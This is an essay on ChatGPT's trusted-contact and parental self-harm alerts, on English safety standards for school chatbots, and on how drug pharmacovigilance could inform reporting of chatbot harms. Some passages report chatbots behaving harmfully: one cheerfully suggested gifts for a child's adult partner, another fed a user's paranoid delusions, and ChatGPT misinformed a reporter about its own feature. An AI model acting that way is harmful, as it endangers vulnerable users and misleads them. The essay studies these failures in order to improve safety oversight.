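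Once the contact has accepted, software monitors the user's conversations. At launch in May, OpenAI described the trigger as talk of self-harm that indicates a serious safety concern, while its help page now refers to suicide. If the software flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to get in touch with that person first. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether the danger looks serious, and no alert goes out without this review. OpenAI aims to finish it within an hour.

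If the reviewers also find the flagged conversation concerning, OpenAI sends the contact a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. The message names the user, gives the general reason for the alert, and asks the contact to check in. OpenAI doesn't share the conversation with the contact. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask directly about suicide, listen, and help the person find further support, and tells them they are not responsible for keeping the person safe.

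Warning the user first may be the most useful part of the design, since some people will call their friend before OpenAI sends the alert. The warning also shows users who want to keep the secret which subjects to avoid next time.

The bigger limitation is that people have to set the feature up before they need it, and many don't know it exists. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter found that neither she, her editor nor several other users had ever seen ChatGPT mention it. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either. When she asked ChatGPT in voice mode, it suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work in voice mode and that adoption has been good, but gave no numbers.

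Suicide prevention experts had mixed views. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention non-profit, held focus groups with people who live with suicidal thoughts. Participants wanted something like this so they could choose a person in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was less sure about people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. Seriously suicidal people often believe they are a burden on others, and may not want to nominate one of them. Trusted Contact probably works best for people who already have someone to talk to.

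A user could presumably name a therapist or a teacher, if that person agreed. Few professionals would want the role, because an alert might arrive at three in the morning, with no details and possibly a legal duty to act on it. A professional is more likely to hear about an alert from a relative or friend of the user who received it.

### Alerts to parents

For teenagers, the alert goes to a parent or guardian. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) described the original design, in which parent and teenager link their accounts, software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and trained staff review what it finds. OpenAI acknowledged that it would sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, and said it preferred this to staying silent.

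The list of triggers has since grown. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, reviewers also look for behaviour that may point to disordered eating, and a parent may get a message if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about violence. Staff check the self-harm and eating cases before sending an alert, but the checks on deactivated accounts may differ. Parents learn the type of concern but cannot get a transcript, even from OpenAI's support staff. Alerts are on by default for linked accounts. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does so.

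Outside testers have found these alerts unreliable. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's media organisation Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, but no parent account received an alert. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes the same tests from inside the Institute. Some of the conversations lasted an hour. Four alerts arrived during the wider testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

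OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its account-linking process, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). After the tests, it disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. An hour-long conversation on such an account could end before alerts start working, though Fowler says some failures came well after that delay.

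According to the Institute, the system responds more to an account's accumulated history than to the severity of any one message. This interpretation is better supported than a detection rate based on the two alerts in that headline, because a single conversation uses many prompts and some of them may not have warranted an alert. Waiting for a pattern is a reasonable way to avoid false alarms, but it means a parent may not be alerted the first time a teenager tells anyone about wanting to die.

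A teenager who signs up as an adult may not get even that. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that ChatGPT automatically puts users in the teenage version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute spent a week sending about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts. They mentioned puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote that they were 13, but ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teenage version. It is also unclear how many families have linked accounts, as the Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* pointed out in August.

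### What England expects of school products

A school can instead provide a chatbot that alerts its own staff. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), updated in January, sets out safety standards for products supplied to schools and colleges in England. The standards are guidance, phrased mostly as what the department "expects", although they overlap with legal duties on data protection and online safety. According to Education Business' *DfE updates AI safety expectations for schools*, Education Secretary Bridget Phillipson cited high-profile cases that suggested a link between chatbots and self-harm to explain the new material.

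Under the standards, a product for pupils should record their prompts and its own replies. It should alert a supervisor at the school when a pupil looks for harmful content or discloses something that suggests a risk to a child's welfare. High-risk alerts should go within an agreed time to the designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. The supplier should require the school to enter that person's contact details during set-up and should confirm them before activating the product, because an alert sent to someone who has left the school would not protect the child.

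The department also lists signs of distress for the product to detect. These include mentions of suicide or self-harm and less direct signs, such as a sudden increase in requests for help, a spike in use at night, or repeated refusal to end a session. Depending on how serious the signs are, the product should point the pupil to support pages or send a flag to the safeguarding lead. Its replies should always direct a distressed pupil to human help.

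Some of the standards address harm that builds up slowly. Teachers should get figures on how long each pupil uses the product, how often pupils ask it to do their thinking for them, and how personal their exchanges are, without seeing the exchanges. The safeguarding lead should also hear about repeated disclosures that suggest emotional dependence. A teacher who notices that a pupil has withdrawn from her friends could learn from these figures that she has also been talking to the school's chatbot for three hours a night.

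It is harder to say how well actual products do this. Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* assesses Skye, the company's spoken AI maths tutor, against each standard. The monitoring standards apply to Skye because it talks directly to pupils, but this is a supplier's assessment of its own product. The department and the University of Oxford are still working out what the standards mean in practice. In its *Call for Submissions*, AIEOU, an Oxford group that studies AI in education, asks people to send in examples, including imagined ones.

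Aila, an AI assistant that helps teachers create classroom resources, shows that a product can monitor all activity without alerting the school. Oak National Academy's *AI in education*, written for an earlier version of the monitoring standards, says that Oak collects data on all activity in Aila. If a teacher creates potentially harmful material, Aila warns the teacher and stops the activity in real time, but Oak says it cannot alert supervisors or senior leaders. This matters little for a tool that only teachers use, and the current standards cover only products for pupils. Still, a school told that a product "monitors all activity" should ask who receives the alerts.

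School alerts don't cover pupils' personal accounts. If a conversation on a personal account sets off an alert, it goes to a linked parent, and the school finds out only if the parent tells them.

### How many alerts would be right

Few people show signs of planning suicide in any given week, so most alerts from even a good detector will be false. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, or 150 in every 100,000, have conversations that contain explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

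If we assume that the software catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it catches 135 of the 150 and misses 15. It also wrongly flags about 999 of the other 99,850 users. Of the 1,134 alerts, 135 are correct, or about 12%.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test for a disease this rare may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions, again for 100,000 users in one week.

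| Users showing signs | Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | People missed | Share of alerts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15% | 90% | 1% | 135 | 999 | 15 | 12% |
| 0.15% | 90% | 0.1% | 135 | 100 | 15 | 57% |
| 0.15% | 50% | 0.1% | 75 | 100 | 75 | 43% |
| 1.5% | 90% | 1% | 1,350 | 985 | 150 | 58% |

If human reviewers dismissed nine out of ten false flags and kept all the true ones, the false alarm rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and more than half of the alerts sent would be correct. A stricter filter would also cut false alarms, but it would probably miss more people. If it caught only half of those at risk, it would miss 75 people instead of 15.

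OpenAI can't rely on reviewers alone. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users by the company's count, so if the alerts covered all of them, the rates in the first example would produce over 11 million flags a week. No small team could read that many, let alone each within an hour. Either few people have signed up, or the software flags far fewer than 1% of users, in which case it may well miss more of the people at risk. The lack of alerts in the Institute's tests is consistent with a strict filter.

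A school might have one counsellor and 1,000 pupils who all use its chatbot every week. If the first example's rates applied and nobody screened the alerts, the counsellor would receive about eleven a week, of which one or two would be correct. At half an hour each, they would take nearly six hours. Over a 39-week school year, the counsellor would have about 390 conversations because of false alarms, and the software would still miss someone about every seven weeks.

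It may be worth having seven or eight unnecessary conversations to find a pupil who may be planning suicide, and some of the pupils the software flagged by mistake may be glad that somebody asked. But within a few months the counsellor may learn that alerts are usually wrong and start leaving them until the end of the week.

The share of alerts that are correct could be higher or lower in a real school. OpenAI's 0.15% is an initial estimate for users of all ages, and the company warns that it may change. If pupils were ten times as likely to show signs of suicidal planning, 58% of the alerts would be correct. But a 1% false alarm rate may be optimistic for software that looks for everything on the department's list, which includes references to depression, anxiety and psychosis. A psychology class writing essays on these topics could set off a dozen alerts in an evening. Under the monitoring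 standards, reports should not overburden staff, but there is no limit on false alarms.

A false alarm also does less harm when the recipient can see what caused it. If a school's product has logged the exchange, an authorised member of staff could see from the log within a minute that the pupil was quoting *Hamlet*. A parent who gets an alert from OpenAI has no transcript and can find out only by asking the teenager. OpenAI withholds the transcript to protect the teenager's privacy, which is a good reason, but it means a false alarm can lead to a difficult conversation at home.

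### Whether the alert reaches the right person

Practitioners who work with vulnerable young people generally want chatbots to connect these young people with a human. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, published in August, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners in the United States, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, had prepared twelve messages from imaginary children in trouble, based on documented cases of harm, and collected two real chatbot replies to each. Each practitioner looked at two or three of these scenarios and explained how they would respond to the child before judging the chatbot replies.

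Most of them thought that a chatbot should link users to human support and not try to replace it. They objected to flat refusals, which might convince a child who had finally asked for help that none was available. They also saw dangers that a filter for forbidden words would miss. In one scenario, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and the chatbot cheerfully suggested some.

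Fowler reports that ChatGPT's teenage version more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult after the August launch. But when the Institute's clinical reviewers thought a prompt called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in only 23% of its replies, down from 33% before the launch.

Cha and colleagues interviewed practitioners in July and August 2025, before OpenAI offered alerts to parents or trusted contacts, so the practitioners' support for human help is not an endorsement of either feature. The researchers mention Trusted Contact as an example of what the practitioners had asked for, but warn that a guardian who monitors a user could violate the user's privacy, or could be the person causing the harm. Some practitioners had made a related point about chatbots that tell children to talk to a parent. One said that if there is no food in the house because of a parent's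 addiction, going straight to that parent could make matters worse.

This objection applies much more to parental alerts than to Trusted Contact, because an adult user can choose any willing adult as their contact. A teenager can link only to a parent or guardian, and to only one, so they cannot choose an aunt or a favourite teacher. A teenager who becomes afraid of the linked parent can end the link, but OpenAI then tells that parent. Leaving the transcript out of the alert offers some protection, since an abusive parent would not learn what the child had said about them.

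When alerting parents could endanger a child, a school's safeguarding lead is a better recipient, because this is someone outside the family whose job includes deciding whether it is safe to involve the parents. This is the strongest argument for sending alerts to a professional.

However, a pupil who knows that the chatbot alerts the school may stop confiding in it. One of the 19 practitioners thought that a reply correctly describing school staff as mandatory reporters, whom the law requires to report suspected abuse, would scare most children out of seeking help. Cha and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that children withhold sensitive information when adults can't assure them of confidentiality. This makes the worry credible, but it doesn't establish how many pupils at a given school would stop confiding in the chatbot.

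Most of the young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice tell nobody about it, so privacy is probably part of the attraction. Monitoring may therefore drive students to an unmonitored chatbot on their own phones, and the school may take the resulting drop in alerts as good news. Schools can't avoid this problem by keeping the monitoring secret. The Department for Education notes that, under the UK data protection regulator's code on children's privacy, children should get a clear explanation if someone is tracking them.

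### What the developer learns

A helper who receives an alert learns about the user but almost nothing about the product. A trusted contact learns that a friend may be suicidal, but can't tell whether ChatGPT urged the friend to call someone or helped to hide the problem. OpenAI's reviewers can see this because they can read the conversation. But OpenAI describes their task as assessing the danger to the user, with no mention of checking whether ChatGPT's replies made things worse.

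OpenAI may not learn whether the alert was right, either. A contact might rush over and find that the friend was writing a novel. OpenAI gives contacts detailed advice about what to say to the person, but no dedicated way to report what they found. The help page has a chat bubble for general feedback, and parents with questions about an alert can contact support. People could use either to report a mistake, but OpenAI doesn't ask them to.

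School products have a more formal route, because the Department for Education expects every supplier to have a complaints mechanism for escalating safety problems and resolving them quickly. A safeguarding lead could use this mechanism to report that an AI maths tutor had responded coldly to a distressed child. If the supplier had built the tutor on another company's model, that company could correct the model only after the supplier passed on the complaint.

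OpenAI could learn more by following each alert with one question to the recipient about whether the person had been in danger. Even incomplete answers would give it a rough idea of how many alerts are false. The answers wouldn't cover people the software missed, because nobody receives an alert about them. To learn about those cases, OpenAI needs someone to notice the harm independently and report it without being asked, as pharmacists and doctors already do when they suspect a medicine has hurt a patient.

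## How drug safety reporting turns scattered reports into a warning

A doctor or pharmacist who suspects that a medicine has harmed a patient can file a report, called spontaneous because it isn't part of a planned study. A single report proves very little, since people taking medicines also fall ill for other reasons. But regulators have collected these reports for more than sixty years, and by combining them they have found dangers that trials missed.

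### Why trials miss some harms

Regulators approve medicines mainly on evidence from trials, which are too small to show rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one person in 10,000, and its maker tests it on 3,000 people. There is a 74% chance that none of them gets liver failure. Even if one does, a single case won't show whether the drug caused it. If five million people then take the drug, about 500 will get liver failure.

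Trials also leave out many of the people who later take the drugs. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* (Omachonu, Uzuh and colleagues, 2026) notes that most people treated for depression at an ordinary outpatient practice would not have qualified for a typical antidepressant trial, and that drug developers usually exclude pregnant women. In trials of four widely prescribed drugs, the share of participants over 65 was often less than half the share among people who take those drugs.

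Most trials are short, too. Antipsychotic drugs can cause tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements, but often only after months or years of treatment. About a quarter of people treated with these drugs have it, yet a trial that ends after eight weeks won't show it.

Late discoveries are therefore common. Of 222 new treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010, 71 (32%) later had a safety event, a median of 4.2 years after approval. Some of these events were withdrawals, but others were only official safety notices, so fewer than 32% of the drugs turned out to be too dangerous to sell.

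### Thalidomide and the first yellow cards

In the late 1950s, doctors prescribed thalidomide, a sedative from the German company Chemie Grünenthal, for anxiety, insomnia and nausea in pregnancy. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes an early warning from Leslie Florence, who wrote to the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had taken the drug for eight months to two years. They had tingling in the feet and hands, cold extremities and cramps at night, and improved when they stopped taking it.

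The warning that thalidomide might cause birth defects came in 1961. An Australian doctor, William McBride, wrote to *The Lancet* that about 1.5% of babies normally had congenital malformations, compared with up to 20% of those whose mothers had taken the drug during pregnancy. At about the same time, Dr Lenz raised the same suspicion at a paediatric meeting in Germany, according to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*. By then, doctors around the world had seen some 3,000 babies with malformed or missing limbs and similar defects.

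These doctors wrote to journals and spoke at meetings because nobody had the job of collecting what they saw. The UK set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964 to gather these reports. The MHRA, the medicines regulator that now runs the scheme, describes its purpose as early warning in *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*. MDDUS's *Seeing yellow* credits the design to a doctor named Inman, who proposed distinctive yellow, postage-paid cards. He worked from principles set by Sir Derrick Dunlop, including speed, confidentiality and a commitment from professionals to report suspicions. Because the scheme asks for suspicions, a doctor can report in a few minutes instead of waiting, perhaps for years, until she is sure.

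At first only doctors could file reports, according to *Testing Treatments*. Nurses, pharmacists, coroners and others followed, and patients and carers have been able to report since 2005. The scheme now also covers medical devices, including software and AI (NHS Scotland, *Yellow Card Scheme*, 2026).

### One report's path through the system

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman starts a new painkiller and notices three weeks later that her skin has turned yellow. She mentions it at the pharmacy, and the pharmacist files a report.

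A regulator can accept the report as a case only if it has an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected product and an adverse event. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), an international standard that took effect in the EU in March 2026, lists these requirements. "Identifiable" means only that there is good reason to believe the person exists. The patient's age or sex is enough, and the reporter can stay anonymous. But a note that "twenty patients felt sick" does not count as a case until someone supplies details of a particular patient. A social media username is not enough by itself either.

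Regulators and companies then code each report, which means translating the description of the problem into a standard term from a shared medical dictionary called MedDRA, while keeping the reporter's own words on file. Without coding, a computer that counts words would treat "jaundice" from the pharmacist, "went yellow" from the woman and "icterus" from her doctor as three different problems.

Somebody also has to check for duplicates. The woman's doctor may have reported the same jaundice, and the manufacturer may have heard about it from her and forwarded a third report. If nobody notices, her one case is counted as three, the usual minimum for a statistical warning.

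The regulator or the manufacturer may then ask the reporter for more information, starting with cases that are both serious and unexpected. The date she started the drug matters most. *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions* (Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard completeness score that drops by 50% if a report doesn't show how long after starting the drug the problem began. A missing age, sex, outcome or reason for treatment lowers the score by 30%.

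An assessor can now judge how likely it is that the painkiller caused the jaundice, often using a scale from WHO-UMC, the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring centre in Uppsala. To count as "certain", a case needs plausible timing, a specific and objective medical event, no other disease or drug that could explain it, and a plausible recovery after the patient stopped the drug. Usually it also needs evidence from restarting the drug. A "probable" case needs only a reasonable response to stopping and no other likely cause. A case is "possible" if something else could explain it equally well, or if nobody knows what happened after the patient stopped. If the woman also drank heavily, her case would probably be rated "possible".

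Few reports are rated higher than that. *Factors associated with the completeness of information provided* (Dubrall, Christ and colleagues, 2025) used a random sample of 479 German reports that assessors had already rated on this scale. Two were certain, 38 probable, 234 possible and one unlikely, while 204 contained too little information to judge. Assessors also disagree. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* (Hammad, Afsar and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which agreement was only "fair" or worse. In Germany, assessors don't routinely rate every report, and this seems reasonable. One case rated "possible" is weak evidence, but forty similar cases may be strong evidence even if nobody can say which of the forty patients the drug harmed.

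### What stopping and restarting a drug can show

Suppose the woman stops the painkiller and her skin returns to normal. Pharmacologists call this a positive dechallenge. It supports the suspicion, but not very strongly, because many illnesses go away without treatment and others come and go. People also tend to stop a drug when they feel worst, and would often have improved soon anyway. If her doctor treated the jaundice at the same time, that treatment could explain the recovery.

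If she later takes the painkiller again and the jaundice returns, that is a positive rechallenge, which Hammad and colleagues rank among the strongest evidence of cause in drug safety. An unrelated illness could have cleared up by coincidence when she stopped the drug, but it is much less likely to have also happened to return when she restarted it.

Reports on the painkiller flupirtine show why a problem that returns when a patient takes a drug again is more informative than one that improves when the patient stops. *Correlation versus Causation?* examined 226 reports of liver and bile-duct problems in people who had taken flupirtine. In 15 cases the patient took the drug again, mostly without medical supervision, and the problem returned or got worse in 13 of the 14 cases with a known outcome. Among 59 patients whose reports didn't mention any other medicines, at least 32 got better after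 stopping flupirtine, but people in pain often take several painkillers, and these patients may have stopped other, unreported ones at the same time.

Doctors can rarely justify giving someone a drug again just to see whether the harm recurs, so most of this evidence comes from accidents and from patients who didn't connect the drug to the harm. For some harms, such as a death or a birth defect, neither test is possible.

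### Counting reports against other reports

The woman's report joins thousands of others in a database. Regulators would most like to know how many people took the painkiller and how many of them developed jaundice, but spontaneous reports supply neither number. Most reactions are never reported, and nobody files a report when a drug causes no problems.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, proposed a way round this, which they tested on the Yellow Card database. They compared reports with other reports. If jaundice makes up a much larger share of the reports on this painkiller than of the reports on other drugs, somebody should look into it. The proportional reporting ratio is

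PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

where

- a is the number of reports on the product that mention the event,
- b is the number of reports on the product that don't mention it,
- c is the number of reports on all other products that mention the event,
- d is the number of reports on all other products that don't mention it.

The same calculation works for chatbots. Suppose a register holds 6,000 reports, 1,000 about product A and 5,000 about all other chatbots. The event we are checking for is delusions.

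| | Mention delusions | Don't mention delusions | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product A | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other chatbots | c = 50 | d = 4,950 | 5,000 |

Delusions appear in 30 of 1,000 reports on product A, or 3%, and in 50 of 5,000 reports on all other products, or 1%. The PRR is 3% divided by 1%, which is 3.

A second figure, chi-squared, helps show whether chance could easily explain the difference. Across the register, 80 of the 6,000 reports mention delusions. If those 80 were spread evenly, product A would have about 13 of them, but it has 30. Chi-squared measures how far all four counts in the table are from an even spread, and here it is about 25. A value of 4 or more would occur by chance less than one time in twenty.

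A signal is a pattern that suggests a new or changed risk and justifies investigation. Evans and colleagues treated a result as a signal if the PRR was at least 2, chi-squared was at least 4 and there were at least three cases. Product A easily meets all three criteria. Researchers still use these thresholds. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* applied them to antibiotics in a Japanese database. It added a correction because, if researchers test enough pairs of drugs and events, some will meet the thresholds by chance.

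### Why the ratio is not a risk

A PRR of 3 does not mean that users of product A are three times as likely to have delusions. Suppose A has 100 million users and all the other chatbots together have another 100 million. Then A has 30 reports of delusions per 100 million users, and the others have 50. A has fewer reports of delusions per user even though its PRR is 3, because its users report little else.

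The ratio can also change without any change in users' mental health. If A's developer fixed a fault that had produced 500 of the other reports, later batches might contain 30 mentions of delusions in 500 reports, and the PRR would be 6. If every chatbot caused delusions equally often, and users reported everything in the same way, each chatbot's PRR would be about 1, however many people were harmed. The ratio therefore helps to find a product that is worse than its rivals, but it is nearly useless for a fault they all share unless the comparison includes some other kind of product.

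Publicity also distorts the comparison. Suppose product A had drawn only 10 reports of delusions out of 980, for a PRR of about 1. A newspaper then runs a story about A and psychosis, and 20 readers who recognise what happened to a relative send in reports. A now has 30 out of 1,000, and the whole signal is due to the story. Those 20 reports may all be true, and the register is better for having them. But relatives of people who used other chatbots saw no such story, so the comparison is no longer fair. A chi-squared test can't rule out this distortion, because the extra reports aren't due to chance.

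The kind of person who uses a product also affects how dangerous it looks in the reports. Omachonu and colleagues describe an analysis of 962 reports on esketamine, a nasal spray for depression that hasn't responded to other treatment, from the drug's first year on the US market. The reporting odds ratio, a measure similar to the PRR, was 5.75 for completed suicide when esketamine was compared with all other drugs. But people who take esketamine are severely depressed, unlike most people who take other drugs. When the analysts compared it with venlafaxine, an antidepressant, the signals for suicide attempts and completed suicide disappeared, although one for suicidal thoughts remained. Lonely or distressed people may well prefer certain chatbots, which would then look dangerous in the same way even if they did no harm.

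Screening therefore produces a list of things to check. Evans and colleagues screened 15 new drugs with many reports and got 481 signals. On inspection, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about and 13% were probably due to the patient's disease. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further work. Finding so many known reactions shows that the method picks up real ones, but someone still had to go through all 481 signals.

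### From a signal to a changed drug

Experts then read the reports behind a signal together. At the Uppsala centre, they prioritize the signals that matter most for public health and usually want more than one case. According to UMC's *Clinical assessment*, they judge a series of cases by the criteria the statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965 for deciding whether one thing causes another, and they also search the scientific literature.

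Sometimes reports can't show whether a drug caused the harm. Young people with depression may become suicidal whether or not they take antidepressants, so a report of a suicidal teenager on an antidepressant is weak evidence that the drug was responsible. The FDA pooled 24 placebo-controlled trials with more than 4,400 young patients and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in 4% of those on antidepressants and 2% of those on placebo. In October 2004 it ordered a prominent warning on all antidepressants. Thalidomide's harm was easier to identify from reports because missing limbs are rare and obvious. Chatbot harms such as depression and suicidal thinking are more like the antidepressant case, so a register of reports would probably need to be supplemented by trials or large follow-up studies.

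If the experts are convinced, the regulator (the MHRA) can have a drug's label changed, narrow the conditions for which doctors may prescribe it, or move it from open sale to prescription only, according to *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries*.

The painkiller flupirtine had been on sale in Germany since the 1980s when, in 2013, the German regulator asked for a European review after a rise in reports of liver problems. Most German reports of adverse drug reactions had come from professionals. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues, 2026) notes that consumers supplied only 10% of those filed between 1978 and 2016. Later in 2013, European regulators limited flupirtine to short-term treatment of acute pain in adults who couldn't take other painkillers, for no more than two weeks and with weekly liver tests. In 2018 they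 found that doctors weren't following these limits closely enough and that serious liver injuries were still occurring, and the drug came off the market. The reports changed how doctors used flupirtine and eventually led to its withdrawal, but this took about three decades from its launch.

The limits on flupirtine also show why a regulator has to tell professionals about risks and check whether they act on the warnings. In the UK, the MHRA publishes warnings in a bulletin called *Drug Safety Update*. Such warnings go back to the early years of the Yellow Card scheme. In *Happy 50th birthday, Yellow Cards* (2014), Aronson, who entered medical school in 1964, recalls that the first handout in his clinical pharmacology course was a "yellow peril", a leaflet from the committee that ran the scheme. It warned that the antibiotic chloramphenicol could cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells.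 A pharmacist who gets such a leaflet learns what to look for and sees that somebody reads the reports.

### What doctors, pharmacists and patients each add

A doctor can supply a diagnosis, test results and what happened after the patient stopped the drug. A pharmacist is more likely to know the exact dose and the patient's other medicines. Whether doctors or pharmacists report more depends on the country. *Reporting, Monitoring, and Handling of Adverse Drug Reactions in Australia* found that pharmacists sent 16% of national reports in 2016 and doctors 4%. Of 555 reports to one hospital committee between 2012 and 2016, hospital pharmacists wrote 471 and doctors 52, though some of the pharmacists may have been reporting what a doctor had noticed. In Germany, physicians sent 69,976 reports and pharmacists 42,396 between 2018 and 2021.

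Consumers sent 121,144, more than both together. The evidence is now fairly clear that patient reports are worth having, which regulators used to question. *Patient Participation and the Use of Ehealth Tools for Pharmacoviligance* describes a comparison of 5,180 patient reports and 20,949 professional ones that the Yellow Card scheme received between October 2005 and September 2007. A similar proportion of each was serious, but the patients listed more suspected reactions per report and described them in more detail.

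Patients also report things that professionals miss. *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* cites a review in which 11% to 35% of the reactions patients reported were missing from professionals' voluntary reports. Patients write more about how bad a symptom is and how it affects their daily lives, which a blood test won't show. *Comparison of Patient Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Systems in Nine Selected Countries* adds that combining patients' and professionals' reports yields more potential signals.

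Consumers' reports are also about as complete as professionals'. Dedefo and colleagues checked 17,897 British and Canadian reports on diabetes drugs for basic details such as age, sex and outcome. In the UK, reports sent straight to the regulator contained 80% of these details when they came from consumers and 82% when they came from professionals, while reports that arrived through drug companies contained 69%. In Canada, reports from drug companies contained only 57%, compared with 82% for direct reports. Whether the companies lost the details or never asked for them, it seems better for people to report to the regulator than to the manufacturer.

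All this weakens one argument for relying on professionals to report chatbot harm, since ordinary users might do it nearly as well. But professionals and families matter most for harms that the user can't recognise. Unlike a patient who gets a rash after taking a tablet, a user whose chatbot has persuaded him that his neighbours are spying on him doesn't know that anything is wrong. He is more likely to recommend the chatbot than to report it.

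### The law behind the reports

Drug safety reporting would work much less well if it depended on goodwill. A licence covers a particular medicine with known ingredients, so two pharmacists who name the same product mean the same thing, which is not always true of a chatbot that its developer keeps updating. In the UK, new medicines under extra monitoring carry a black triangle on the label so that professionals know to report every suspected reaction.

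A licence also gives its holder duties. Under the international guideline, a company should generally report a case that is both serious and unexpected within 15 days. The 15 days start when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, has the four minimum elements. The company remains responsible even if it outsources its helpline, whatever its contracts say. It must also treat what it learns from a lawsuit as a spontaneous report. If ChatGPT were a licensed medicine, the suit over Bowen Wan's death would probably have given OpenAI about two weeks to file a report.

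Such duties can greatly increase the number of reports, as seems to have happened in Germany. An EU directive required companies to send the European database reports of non-serious reactions as well as serious ones, with a transition period that ended in November 2017. Non-serious reports there then rose from 0.9 per 10,000 patients with prescriptions in 2017 to 9.5 in 2020, and Dubrall and colleagues think the new duty is the most likely reason. Reports of serious reactions hardly changed. The directive clearly increased reporting, but it is less clear whether it helped anyone find a dangerous drug sooner.

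The regulator also needs the power to act on what it finds, which Britain's lacked when the Yellow Card scheme began in 1964. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* recounts that the Medicines Act of 1968 took effect only in 1971, when a new government agency gained the power to approve or refuse new drugs. Until then, the committee that collected the reports could warn doctors and try to persuade companies, but it had no such legal power. Even after 1971, the Act left thousands of older drugs on sale without further review, including Primodos, a hormone pregnancy test. A committee set up in 1975 to assess these older drugs didn't finish until 1990. The public register that Bockting and colleagues want for chatbots would start with about as little power as the Yellow Card scheme had in 1964, unless the law that created it also gave someone the power to order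 changes.

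## Why most harms go unreported

Even a regulator with the power to order changes can act only on the harms it hears about, and drug regulators hear about very few. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries to estimate under-reporting, the share of adverse drug reactions that are never reported. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, the median was 94%.

Nobody can count missing reports directly, so the review compared spontaneous reports with the number of reactions expected from closer monitoring in hospitals or general practices, as *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* explains. Writers still rely on the result twenty years later, sometimes imprecisely. *Educational Interventions Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* (Chiang, Rode and Sarkar, 2025) gives it as "up to 94%", but 94% was the median, so about half of the studies must have found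 more under-reporting.

Doctors don't reliably report even the worst reactions. In toxic epidermal necrolysis, which is often fatal, large areas of skin die and peel away. Canada had 674 episodes in six years, and its national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them. Reporting was much better at one Australian centre, where 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. For a new kind of harm, 94% is a reasonable starting assumption, but the rate varies widely.

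### Why professionals don't report

Professionals give mostly mundane reasons for not reporting. Chiang and colleagues list not knowing about the reporting system, lacking time, being unsure whose job it is, and getting too little information from the patient. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020), a review of 13 studies, found that about a third of healthcare professionals didn't know how to report.

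All of these reasons apply to chatbots, some more strongly. A pharmacist who hears about a chatbot's bad advice may assume the patient's doctor will report it, while the doctor assumes the pharmacist will. The patient may not know which version of the chatbot she used.

Surveys that ask people why they didn't report a harm miss those who never noticed one. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* describes a survey of 132 healthcare professionals, of whom 82 (62%) said they had always reported suspected reactions when they became aware of them. But 43 of those 82 had never filed a report, and said they would have if they had ever recognised a suspected reaction. The other 89 professionals in the survey had recognised at least one, and 50 of them (56%) had let at least one go unreported.

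Some of the 43 may have rarely seen patients on medicines in their jobs. Others had presumably seen drug reactions and attributed them to something else. A poster about the reporting form won't help them much, since they already intend to use it.

### What has raised reporting

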